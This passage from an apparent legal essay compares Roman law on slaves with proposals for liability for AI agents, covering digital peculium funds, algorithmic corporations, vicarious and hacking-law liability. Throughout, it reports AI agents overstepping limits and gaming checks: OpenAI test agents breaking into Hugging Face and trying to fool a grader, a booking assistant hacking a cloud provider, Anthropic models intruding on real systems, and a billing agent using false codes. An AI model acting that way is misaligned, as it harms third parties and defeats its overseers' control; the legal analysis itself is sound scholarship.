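An owner who had known about the wrong could not hand over the slave instead of paying. In Scott's translation, the jurist Ulpian says of a slave who kills with his owner's knowledge that "the owner himself committed the homicide". Another jurist, Paul, concludes that an owner has knowledge in the legal sense only if he could have prevented the wrong. His example is an owner who sees his slave injure someone on the far side of a river and can do nothing about it. An owner who could have prevented the wrong had to pay in full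 even if the slave later died.

### Paying for a slave's deals

Different rules applied when a slave bought, sold or borrowed. The praetor, the magistrate in charge of lawsuits, gave the other party several ways to sue the master.

The master owed the full amount if he had authorised the deal. Gaius thought this fair because the other party had relied on the master's credit, not the slave's. The master also owed the full amount if he had put the slave in charge of a shop or a ship and the deal was part of that job. In Scott's translation, Ulpian gives the example of a shipmaster whose job is to carry vegetables or hemp. If he agrees to carry marble instead, the agreement does not bind the shipowner.

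For other deals, the master was usually liable only up to the value of the slave's *peculium*, a fund the master let the slave manage. It could include money, land, unpaid debts and even other slaves. It still belonged to the master, who could add to it or take it back. The master could deduct whatever the slave owed him before paying a creditor. The jurists justified this by presuming that a diligent master would have collected his own debt first.

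Two other rules limited the master's advantage. He had to pay for whatever the slave had spent for his benefit, even if this was more than the peculium. If he knew that the slave was using the peculium to trade, he had to share the assets of that business with the other creditors in proportion to what each was owed, instead of taking his share first.

### One loss, three results

Suppose that a slave has a peculium of 100 and causes a loss of 300.

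In the first case, the slave takes 300 from a customer for grain, without his master's authority, and never delivers it. The customer can recover at most 100, the amount in the peculium, or 60 if the slave owes his master 40. If the slave spent 150 of the money on propping up his master's house, the master must pay that 150 and, if the slave owes him nothing, another 100 from the peculium.

The master's knowledge could also affect how much the customer got. Suppose the slave's whole peculium, worth 100, is invested in the grain business, and he owes 100 to his master and 300 to the customer. Under the ordinary rule, the master deducts his 100 and the customer gets nothing. If the master knew about the business, he and the customer share the 100 in proportion to their claims, so the customer gets 75.

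In the second case the master has appointed the slave to run his grain shop. Selling grain is the slave's job, so the master owes the customer the full 300, even if the peculium holds less.

In the third case the slave burns down a neighbour's barn. (This example ignores that Roman law multiplied the damages for some wrongs.) The master's liability is now limited to the value of the slave instead of the value of the peculium. If the slave is worth 200, the master will probably hand him over, leaving the neighbour 100 short. If the slave is worth 500, the master will probably pay the 300. If the master watched the slave light the fire and could have stopped him, the master owes the full 300 whatever the slave is worth.

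The customer in the first case could have asked about the slave's authority and his peculium before paying, but the neighbour had no such chance. Z, the cloud provider in Singapore's invented case, is like the neighbour because it never agreed to deal with Alice's agent. The noxal rule is therefore the closest Roman equivalent for Z's case, although most modern proposals draw on the rules about deals.

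### Handing over an agent

As with the Roman rule on animals, Company Y would lose almost nothing by handing over one copy of Alice's booking assistant, while the developer would pay almost any damages to avoid handing over the whole model. The noxal rule was a compromise in Rome, but for AI agents it would mean either almost no liability or full liability, depending on whether "the agent" is the copy or the model.

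In one case in the Digest, a slave is in charge of a ship, and a sailor who belongs to his peculium does some damage. The owner may hand over only the sailor, unless the slave in charge ordered the damage or knowingly allowed it. Many AI agents also work by starting other agents. Under a similar rule, a company could give risky steps to cheap sub-agents and surrender only those when something went wrong.

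Shutting the agent down instead would not compensate Z, and it could destroy evidence. Gaius reports that an owner could escape liability by handing over the slave's dead body. If a company could escape liability by deleting an agent, it would have a reason to delete the agent and its records quickly.

The rule that liability follows the wrongdoer is more useful. If Y sold its assistant to another company after the hack, Z could sue the buyer without finding out who owned the assistant at the time of the hack. Buyers would then have a reason to check an agent's history. Today a company that buys another's assets often does not take on the seller's liabilities for past wrongs.

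But the rule would have to follow a particular agent, with its accounts, memory and tasks, rather than the model's weights. Otherwise everyone who downloaded an open model would become liable for what one stranger's copy did. Arbel and colleagues point out that "copy" is ambiguous, since someone may copy the weights alone, the weights with their instructions, or the whole conversation so far.

The exception for runaway slaves would be a bad rule for AI agents. An agent that copied itself onto computers outside its operator's control would be like a runaway, and the operator would stop being liable just when the agent became most dangerous. The Animals Act has a better rule, which keeps the last keeper liable until someone else takes over. The exception would not have helped OpenAI in July, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still running on computers that OpenAI could switch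 off.

### What the owner knew

The Roman rule on knowledge is easy to apply to someone who watches an agent break into a server and does not stop it. That person should pay in full. Alice was asleep, so she would keep whatever limit the law put on her liability.

The July break-in is a harder case because OpenAI had monitoring software that would have warned of the attack but had not switched it on. Read literally, the Roman rule would let OpenAI keep the limit on its liability, because it could have prevented the wrong but did not know about it. That would reward a company for not monitoring. A modern version would need to treat a company as knowing whatever reasonable monitoring would have shown it, which brings back part of the law of negligence.

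The Roman rule also depended on the owner knowing about the particular wrong in time to stop it, whereas in the law on animals it is enough to know of the animal's tendency. An AI agent can carry out a hack in minutes, so its operator would seldom know in time. Under the Roman rule, a developer might know from its own tests that an agent sometimes breaks into computers and still keep the limit on its liability every time. For AI agents, knowledge of the tendency seems the better test.

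The Romans did have a sensible rule for wrongs by a slave with several owners. An owner who had known about the wrong owed full damages, while one who had not could hand over the slave instead of paying. Paul adds that the owner who had known could not make the other contribute, because he was being penalized for his own conduct. If the developer knew about a dangerous flaw and Y did not, a similar rule would let Z recover full damages from the developer and limit what Y had to pay.

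### Agents with a job

The rule on shops and ships needs the least change to fit AI agents. A company that puts an agent in charge of its sales or customer service has appointed a manager, and it should be bound by the deals the agent makes in that job. Air Canada had to pay the passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and a Roman lawyer would probably have reached the same result.

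Klaus Heine and Alberto Quintavalla, two legal scholars in Rotterdam, propose something like this in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (2023). Their proposal would make the owner of an AI system responsible for the tasks the system is supposed to perform for the business. For anything else, liability might shift to the producer or programmer.

It is hard to decide what belongs to the task. Nobody appointed Alice's agent to hack into Z, but it did so to book her class. Roman jurists sometimes held the owner liable in similar cases. If a shipmaster borrowed money for repairs and later decided to keep it, the owner still had to repay the lender and had only himself to blame for appointing such a man. When an undertaker's slave robbed a corpse while preparing it for burial, the jurist Labeo allowed a claim modelled on the one for shop managers, in addition to the claims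 for theft and insult. On that approach, Z could argue that an operator should be fully liable for a wrong that its agent commits while doing its job.

Ulpian also discusses a shipmaster who appoints someone else to take his place. The owner was bound by the substitute's deals even if he did not know of the appointment, and perhaps even if he had forbidden it, because people who deal with ships cannot stop to check who appointed whom. The same reasoning supports making a company responsible for deals made by other AI agents that its own agent starts.

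A master who did not want anyone to trade with a slave in his shop could put up a notice. It had to be outside the shop, in plain letters and in a language that local people read. If the slave took it down to deceive a customer, the master was still bound by the contract. Y's terms of service would not meet this standard, because Z had no reason to read them. A modern notice might have to be readable by other companies' agents as well as by people. An operator should not be able to rely on a limit that its own agent has hidden.

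### A digital peculium

The best-known proposal from this comparison is a dedicated fund for each agent. The lawyer Andrew Katz discussed the peculium as a model for software agents in SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome*. He described the Roman rules as a balance between protecting masters from excessive liability and reassuring the people who dealt with their slaves. Ugo Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, developed the idea into what he calls a "digital peculium", with robot traders as an example. He worried that people could be ruined by contracts their robots had made.

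Suppose a company gives its purchasing agent a fund of $50,000, and the agent orders $150,000 worth of parts that nobody wanted. If the order was outside the agent's authority, the supplier could claim up to $50,000. The company would know the most it could lose. The supplier could check the size of the fund before accepting the order and ask for a guarantee if the fund was too small.

A modern fund would need stronger rules than the Roman one. An operator that could withdraw the money whenever it liked, or deduct its own claims first, could leave very little for anyone else. Roman law held a master liable if he fraudulently reduced the peculium, but the creditor had to discover the fraud. A public register of funds and a ban on early withdrawals would be simpler.

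The fund is much less suited to people like Z, who cannot check it in advance or refuse to deal with the agent. The Romans did not generally use it for such people. Ulpian considers a son who rents an upstairs room and is under his father's legal control, much as a slave is under a master's. If something falls from the room and injures a passer-by, the victim cannot claim against the father up to the value of the peculium, because there was no contract. Using a digital peculium to pay Z would therefore extend the Roman rule to victims it left out.

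The fund might also be far too small. If each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had a fund of $10,000, the company could have claimed up to about $7 million in total. But if it could claim only from the one agent it could prove had taken its credentials, it would have got at most $10,000. Several victims might also compete for the same money. Roman law favoured the creditor who first won a judgment, so Z might empty the fund before its customers had discovered the theft. Sharing the money in proportion to each loss would be fairer, but the fund might still be too small to cover the losses.

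### Several remedies at once

Heine and Quintavalla think scholars have paid too much attention to the peculium. They count six Roman remedies for a slave's deals, three with full liability and three with limited liability, and argue that the law on AI should also let several remedies coexist. Lawmakers could then match liability to the kind of work, how independently the system acts and whether the owner has authorised it, instead of having to find one best rule.

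Heine and Quintavalla also draw a lesson from how the Roman rules developed. Most historians think praetors first made masters fully liable and introduced limited liability later. Luuk de Ligt has argued that limited liability came first, because masters had previously owed nothing for their slaves' deals and a sudden move to full liability seems unlikely. Heine and Quintavalla do not think the evidence settles this. They suggest that a lawmaker who cares most about owners would start with limited liability, while one who cares most about the people who deal with slaves would start with full liability. For AI, they think it reasonable to start with limited liability, so that businesses can experiment, and to add stricter remedies later.

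Their general argument for variety is convincing, because an agent that places orders for a company raises different problems from one that breaks into a stranger's server. But all six remedies come from the law on deals, and some of their suggestions for AI go well beyond those remedies. Under the Roman rule on benefits, a master had to pay only for what the slave had spent on his behalf. Heine and Quintavalla propose that an owner who benefits from working with an AI system should compensate the victims even if nobody can tell whether the human or the system caused the breach. The owner could then try to recover the money from the producer. That may be a good rule, but it is much closer to strict liability than to the Roman rule, under which Alice would owe Z no more than the value of her place in the class.

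Starting with limited liability is also easier to defend for contracts than for wrongs. A supplier who dislikes the limit can refuse to deal with the agent, but a stranger whose server the agent attacks would bear losses from other people's experiments without having agreed to.

Heine and Quintavalla acknowledge another difference. A master was liable for a slave's wrong only if the slave had been at fault, and an AI system cannot be at fault in the ordinary sense. They suggest asking instead whether it made a mistake or behaved unpredictably. This seems too vague, since an agent can surprise its owner without wronging anybody. Rhode Island's bill has a better test, which is whether the same conduct by a human would be a tort.

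### Electronic persons

Some proposals go further than a fund that someone else owns and would make the agent itself liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament voted for a resolution on civil law rules for robots, which asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, compensation funds and, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Robots with that status would have to make good any damage they caused. Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Roman law offers a better guide to robot rights than sci-fi*, notes that the Commission could refuse but would have to explain why.

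In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Izumo (2018), in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, considers electronic personhood premature and looks to the digital peculium instead. Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, also rejects full legal personhood for the foreseeable future, but supports new forms of accountability for AI in contract and business law.

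The main practical objection to legal personhood for robots is that a victim who sues a robot recovers nothing if the robot has no money. Someone would have to fund the robot, and the victim would then be in much the same position as with a digital peculium. Personhood could leave the victim worse off if courts treated the robot as the only wrongdoer and excused the people behind it.

The word "person" also causes confusion. Alexander and colleagues distinguish human beings, whom the law recognises as persons because of what they are, from companies, which the law creates. When a country makes a river a legal person, the person is strictly an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river, not the water itself. Lawmakers could likewise create a company to hold an AI agent's money and answer for what the agent does, without deciding whether the agent is conscious or has rights of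 its own.

### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose a company of this kind, which they call an "algorithmic corporation" or "A-corp". Humans would own it and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register would name its owners, so a victim could trace an agent's actions to a human.

The owner would give a secure digital key to an AI manager, which could issue more limited permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to view network settings but not change them, and another might be allowed to spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check these permissions before dealing with an agent, and would not need to know whether it was the same agent as yesterday. The company could not avoid liability for something done in its name by blaming a sub-agent.

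Arbel and colleagues want the law to influence AI agents as well as their owners. They compare holding only humans liable for AI to holding Walmart, but never its employee, liable for murders the employee commits. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve its goals. If a lawsuit can take these away, they argue, a capable agent will avoid wrongs that could get it sued, even if it has no feelings and does not care about the law.

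Heine and Quintavalla doubt this because they think incentives can affect the people who produce and program AI systems but wouldn't work on the systems themselves. The July attack gives each side some support. The prospect of a grader changed the agents' behavior a great deal, but many of them responded by looking for ways to fool the grader. The prospect of a lawsuit might likewise make an agent more careful or just better at hiding what it does.

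The threat is also weaker if an agent has only a short task. Alice's assistant was trying to get a place in a class that was nearly full. Losing money next year would not affect that goal, though an assistant with longer-term goals might behave differently. And if a judgment bankrupted the company, its owner could set up a new one and run another copy of the same model. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding new companies would cost money. How much this helps depends on how much capital the law requires each company to hold.

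A supplier can refuse to deal with an agent that has no valid permission, but an agent breaking into a stranger's server has no reason to show one. If it does not use the company's name, the victim still has to find out who was running it. The company's records may help an investigator who already suspects that company, but they will not necessarily lead an investigator to it.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, by contrast, wants to ban companies run by algorithms because he thinks they would mostly be useful to criminals. Arbel and colleagues answer that agents will act in the economy anyway, and that it is better for them to do so through identifiable companies. This is a good argument for a register, but it does not show that the owners should have limited liability.

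### Who is left to pay?

Arbel and colleagues would let owners have that protection at first, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. An owner could normally lose only what he had put into the company. But he could be personally liable if he had given it too little money, mixed its money with his own or used it to hide a fraud. Anyone who told the agents to do wrong, or carelessly built a harmful system, would also remain liable. If these exceptions proved too weak, Arbel and colleagues would be willing to expand them or remove the limit on liability.

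The exception for underfunded companies may be weak under existing law. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi hit a pedestrian in New York. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares, each with only two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. The state's highest court held that the small amount of insurance was not by itself a reason to make Carlton pay personally.

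An AI developer could divide its work in a similar way. Suppose OpenAI had run its July test through a separate company with few assets. Hugging Face could have sued that company easily but might not have recovered much. To reach OpenAI, it would have had to prove that OpenAI had been careless or had misused the company form. Under unlimited strict liability, it could have claimed the whole loss from OpenAI directly.

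Lawmakers could require each company to hold a large fund or buy insurance. A Roman master could find out a slave's market price, but nobody yet knows how much harm an agent with strong hacking skills might do, so any minimum for the fund or insurance would be partly a guess. If it was too low, the victims would bear the rest of the loss. That is easier to justify when they chose to deal with the agent than when it broke into their servers.

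## Can an AI agent's act count as its company's act, like an employee's?

A Roman who put a slave in charge of his shop had to honour the deals the slave made there. Modern employers are responsible for their employees' wrongs as well as their deals, with no cap on the amount. If a human assistant at Company Y had broken into Z's servers to book Alice's class, Z could probably have made Y pay, even if Y had trained him well and told him never to do such a thing. When an AI agent does the same thing, Z does not have that claim against Y.

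Vicarious liability, which American lawyers often call *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), makes an employer liable for a wrong that an employee, or someone in a very similar position, commits within the scope of his employment. The victim has to show that such a wrong occurred, but not that the employer was careless.

The usual reasons for holding employers liable for their employees' acts do not depend on the worker being human. The employer profits from the work and can choose, train and supervise whoever does it. It can also usually pay damages, which an employee often cannot. Lior quotes the political theorist Harold Laski, who wrote in 1916 that letting employers ignore their employees' wrongs would give up "the most valuable check in the conduct of social life".

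### What counts as part of the job

Lehman and Phelps, in *Scope of Employment*, define the term as what an employee does to further his duties, where the employer has or could have some control over him. Courts interpret this broadly. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival company's bus and caused an accident. His employer had given him printed instructions not to race or obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because he was competing for passengers on its behalf.

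An employee who pursues purely private ends acts outside the scope of his job. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, had a grudge against the company and put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. Morrisons had given him the data for his work, but in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the company was not vicariously liable for his act of revenge. A New York appeal court ruled similarly in a case published on FindLaw. A man's investment advice had allegedly cost the plaintiff more than $300,000, and the court threw out the claims against his firm because he had acted for his own gain.

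### A railway's secret discounts

Early common-law writers thought a company could not commit a crime. The US Supreme Court rejected that view in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), which FindLaw reprints. The railway had published a rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds to carry sugar from New York to Detroit. Its traffic managers secretly agreed to refund 5 cents so that a Detroit dealer would not have his sugar shipped by water. A federal statute banned such rebates. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the company $108,000.

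The railway argued that the fine punished innocent shareholders, and that its directors had not authorised a crime and could not have. The Supreme Court answered that a company profits from its agents' dealings and can act only through them. It described its ruling as "only a step farther" than the civil rule that makes employers liable for their employees' acts. It added that the ban on rebates had been impossible to enforce while the law punished only individuals.

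American courts can therefore convict a company for a crime by a fairly junior employee, if he acted within the scope of his job and at least partly to benefit the company. (English law has traditionally looked for a guilty mind in someone senior.) But the Court attributed to the railway its managers' "knowledge and purposes" as well as their acts, and it is unclear whether an AI agent has any knowledge or purpose to attribute to a company.

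### Why the rule stops at AI

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does. Mishcon de Reya explain the Taskforce's reasoning: a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI system is neither a legal person nor itself liable.

This is probably right about English law today, though the premise is a little too strict, because an employer can be liable for a worker whom the victim could not have sued. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a man's carelessness at work injured his wife, who had the same employer. Spouses could not then sue each other in tort, but the Court of Appeal still made the employer pay. The husband was a person who could be careless, though, and a court would have to go much further to find that a thing such as an AI agent had done wrong.

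American law has a similar obstacle, which Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, describes in Oxford Law Blogs' *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (2019). Courts look for a company's state of mind in the minds of its employees. If the company used an algorithm instead of an employee, there is no mind to examine, so the inquiry ends almost immediately.

An article on Mondaq gives the example of a struggling hospital that has an AI agent send its bills to the government. The hospital tells the agent to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After some months, the agent starts using false billing codes to raise the payments. If a billing clerk did this knowingly, the clerk would be guilty of health care fraud, and the hospital very likely would be too. When the agent does it, the hospital's staff are at worst careless, which is not enough for that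 crime.

### The claims that remain

The Taskforce leaves victims two related ways to hold a company liable. One is that an employer can be vicariously liable if a human employee acted wrongfully while using AI, as Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains. For example, if an OpenAI engineer had carelessly left the monitoring off before the July test, and had owed Hugging Face a duty of care, OpenAI would be liable for his carelessness, however junior he was. But this is still a negligence claim, with the usual problems of duty and foreseeability, and it fails if every employee was careful.

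The other route is a non-delegable duty, like a hospital's duty to its patients. The leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned a ten-year-old girl who suffered a severe brain injury in a school swimming lesson. The council had left the lesson to a contractor, but the Supreme Court held that the council's own duty to the girl covered the contractor's carelessness. Mills & Reeve note that the Taskforce's draft had not mentioned non-delegable duties. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) lists prisons and care homes as other places where these duties may arise. It adds that a hospital that has to pay a patient because of a faulty AI tool could try to recover some of the money from the tool's developer.

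Neither Z nor Hugging Face could rely on these rare duties, which protect people who already depend on the defendant, such as pupils and patients. Even a patient might have difficulty if nobody was careless. Under *Woodland*, the council is liable for a contractor's negligence, and it is not obvious how that rule applies if a careful developer's AI chose badly.

### Algorithms as employees

Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, proposes that courts treat some algorithms as employees when deciding liability. A company would "employ" an algorithm if it had substantial control over the algorithm and benefited substantially from it. The company would then be liable for any civil or criminal harm the algorithm caused, as if a human employee had caused it. Diamantis warns that without a rule like this, companies can reduce their liability by automating, and says that some already do. It is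 hard to know how many, since companies have plenty of other reasons to automate.

It makes sense to require both control and benefit. Requiring only control might make a cloud company liable because it could switch off a customer's agent, even if it had nothing to do with the agent's work, while requiring only benefit would make Alice liable. OpenAI easily met both conditions in July. In Alice's case, Company Y controls much of how the assistant works and earns money from it, and the model's developer might meet both conditions too. English courts can hold two firms vicariously liable for a worker they share. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the Court of Appeal did so after a borrowed fitter's mate damaged a sprinkler system and flooded a factory.

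Lior reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She calls an AI system a "judgment-proof" agent, meaning one that cannot pay, so liability has to pass to its principal, the human or company it works for. She argues that victims can do little to protect themselves, so the principal is the only party lawmakers can usefully push to prevent harm. She borrows the legal scholar Jack Balkin's example of a rabbi who is responsible for the golem, a clay servant from Jewish legend, that he has made. This is a good explanation of who should pay, but it does not answer the Taskforce's objection that an AI system cannot commit a wrong in the first place.

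Huberman (2021) addresses that objection in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* by proposing a new legal category of "pure legal agents", which could commit torts on behalf of the people who deploy them without being legal persons. This would be a legal fiction, but so is treating a company as a person.

Any of these proposals would help Z where everyone had been careful. Z would only have to show that the agent carried out the hack in the course of its work, and that the hack would have been a wrong if an employee had done it. The company would not have to pay for every accident, because an agent that acted like a careful employee would have committed no wrong. But *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) tests such schemes on several criteria, including whether they produce just results and have a realistic chance of adoption, and finds that most of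 the available models fail.

### Judging agents that have no intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, both at Yale, accept that today's AI systems have no intentions in the human sense. They would apply objective standards rather than try to make AI agents resemble employees. These standards measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do, whatever the defendant was thinking.

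They propose two rules. First, where the law requires intent, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, courts should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. If the ordinary standard is already higher than reasonableness, it stays the same. For example, a company that uses AI to manage clients' affairs as a trusted adviser would owe them the highest care, as a human adviser does. In general, nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

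Ayres and Balkin defend this by asking why the law ever considers a defendant's actual thoughts. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to prove that the speaker had some awareness that others could take his words as threats. Without that protection, people might censor themselves for fear of a mistaken conviction. An AI program has no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

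That argument is persuasive when a court would order damages, as in the two worked examples, defamation and copyright. It is less persuasive for serious crimes, because the defendant would still be a company or a human. An engineer who could go to prison for an unreasonable mistake might well refuse to run a test like ExploitGym, even though such tests help developers learn what their models can do.

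### Was breaking into Hugging Face part of the job?

OpenAI had told its agents to obtain flags by only one route. Diamantis would have a court ask the same thing about an agent as about an employee, and under *Limpus*, a worker who breaks an instruction can still be acting within his job.

OpenAI could reply that the bus driver was at least trying to win passengers for his employer, while stolen answers did not help OpenAI measure its models' abilities. It could compare the agents to a salesman who invents orders to meet his target. But the salesman wants the bonus for himself, and an agent has no personal use for one. The agents pursued a high score because of the training and the task OpenAI gave them. A court hearing a civil claim would probably find that the break-in fell within the scope of their work. A criminal court might hesitate, since it would also ask whether they had meant to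 benefit OpenAI. Alice's assistant is an easier case because it hacked Z to do exactly what she had asked for.

Lior relies on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which excludes from the scope of employment an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The result for OpenAI would be much the same, but a narrow reading would be a bigger problem for Lior, because if courts decided that very surprising acts were outside an agent's job, some of the victims she most wants to compensate would get nothing.

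Ayres and Balkin barely need the concept of scope, because they would hold people responsible when "the risks of using the technology are realized". A break-in is an obvious risk of running hacking agents with reduced safeguards, but a less obvious risk of running a booking assistant. A court would have to decide how broadly to describe the risk, as in *Hughes*.

### Where would the guilty mind come from?

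In many civil claims, a court doesn't need to decide whether an AI agent had any thoughts. It can compare the agent's conduct with what a careful employee would have done. Lior wants strict liability for accidents, which lets her mostly set aside the question of what the agent thought, but this also means her proposal is little help to a prosecutor.

Diamantis does want prosecutors to use his rule. But as he pointed out in 2019, an algorithm has no mental state to pass on to the company. Even if the law treats the algorithm as an employee, the intention has to come from something else, such as Ayres and Balkin's presumption.

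Two newer proposals look at how the AI system behaves, though neither would make it a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would treat a system's pursuit of a goal as a stand-in for intention and its ability to predict results as one for foresight. Courts would use both as evidence about the people and companies behind the system. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular purpose.

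The July agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, which is better evidence than most human burglars leave. A court willing to trust such writing as a sign of knowledge would find plenty of it.

The same approach could let a company off in other cases. *AI Gone Rogue*, by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) of the American law firm Ballard Spahr, describes three intrusions that Anthropic found in its own tests. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test environments connected. An employee whose boss tells him that everything on his screen is a simulation does not knowingly break into a real company. If courts attributed an agent's apparent beliefs to its developer, Anthropic might be in a better legal position because it had misinformed its models.

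### Chatbots, job applications and shopping

The best-known ruling on an automated agent is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* points out that the decision did not rest on vicarious liability, although people often cite it as proof that a company is liable for its AI as it would be for an employee. The ruling would be of limited use to Z because Z did not rely on anything Y or its agent said.

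*Mobley v. Workday* comes closer to treating software as a worker. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Every employer turned him down, in one case at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in California for discrimination.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let much of the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to it. She wrote that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Under this theory the agent is Workday, a company that can be sued, and not its software. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected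 group whether or not anyone intends it, so the judge did not have to attribute a state of mind to an algorithm.

In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. As of early December 2026 there was no known final ruling on whether Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

In a third case, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an AI agent that shops for its users. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) reports that Comet entered customers' password-protected Amazon accounts with their consent, and allegedly kept doing so after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The court thought Amazon was likely to win on some of its computer-access claims and issued a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. Comet's visits could be attributed to Perplexity without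 treating the agent as an employee, because Perplexity built Comet to log in to shops. The same reasoning doesn't connect the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI, which did not build its models to carry it out.

### What American hacking law requires

Amazon relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which allows both criminal prosecutions and civil claims. Five of its offences could be relevant to an AI agent's break-in.

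| Offence | State of mind about the intrusion | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | None needed |
| Computer fraud | Knowing access without authorisation | Intent to defraud |
| Sending damaging code or commands | Knowing transmission | Intent to cause damage |
| Reckless damage | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness |
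| Damage and loss | Intentional access without authorisation | None needed |

Cohen and colleagues think the offence of reckless damage could fit. They say a prosecutor could plausibly argue that OpenAI recklessly disregarded a known risk by running its test with safeguards off and a restricted link to the outside world.

But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access itself must be *intentional*, and a company can run a reckless test without intending to enter Hugging Face's servers. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person at OpenAI meant the agents to get in, for which there is no evidence, or persuade a court to count the agents' own apparent intention as the company's. The second argument would combine *New York Central* with something like Ayres and Balkin's presumption. Judges generally resolve real doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, so they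 may be reluctant to be the first to accept this argument.

Hugging Face would have the same difficulty if it sued under the CFAA. The Act lets victims claim for losses caused by a violation, so they must first prove the violation, including intent.

### The student and the worm

Cohen and colleagues also rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to show how weak the computers' security was, and he designed the program to spread without attracting attention. He underestimated how fast it would spread, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding.

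Morris argued that he had not intended any damage. The appeal court upheld his conviction, holding that under the law at the time the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. (Congress later rewrote this part of the Act, and reckless damage became a separate offence.)

The Morris case helps a prosecutor because it shows that a person can be guilty of hacking that his program carries out without further instructions, even if he didn't want the damage. But Morris wrote his program to get into computers he had no right to use, and only the scale of the break-ins surprised him. The July incident differs because the break-in itself was unexpected.

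Cohen and colleagues' other example has the same limitation. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a CFAA claim over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car, but Porsche had meant to send the update.

### Will anyone face charges?

Alston & Bird are more cautious than Cohen and colleagues. If a user tells an agent to hack someone, they expect courts to treat the agent as a tool and convict the user. If the user gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking skills, the result may depend on how foreseeable the intrusion was. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated or authorised, criminal intent becomes much harder to prove. They add that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change this, which could weaken OpenAI's position.

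They also raise wilful blindness, under which courts treat someone as knowing a fact that he deliberately avoided confirming. The Supreme Court has said that he must have believed the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps not to learn it. Failing to switch on monitoring would count only if OpenAI left it off to avoid finding out, and nothing published so far shows that. Even then, the doctrine would establish only that OpenAI knew, and most of the offences in the table require intentional access.

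Past prosecutions suggest that the bar for criminal liability is high. Just Security describes how Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. They instead charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show. By contrast, California's highest court held in *People v. Knoller* (2007) that knowingly endangering another person's life can be enough for murder, even without intending to kill. The defendant's dogs had killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings. But that case concerned a death, and recklessness can be enough for homicide, unlike for a violation of the CFAA's rules on access.

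In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, said in a speech about digital assets that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". But in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order does not change what prosecutors must prove. As of early December 2026, nobody was known to have been charged over the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents.

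Britain has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, which seems to be missing here. A more serious offence in the same Act covers reckless damage, but the defendant must know that his act is unauthorised. The July attack will make the next one easier to foresee, but that alone would not make the next company guilty of hacking, because a company can foresee a break-in without intending one.

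## Must a senior person have had the guilty mind?

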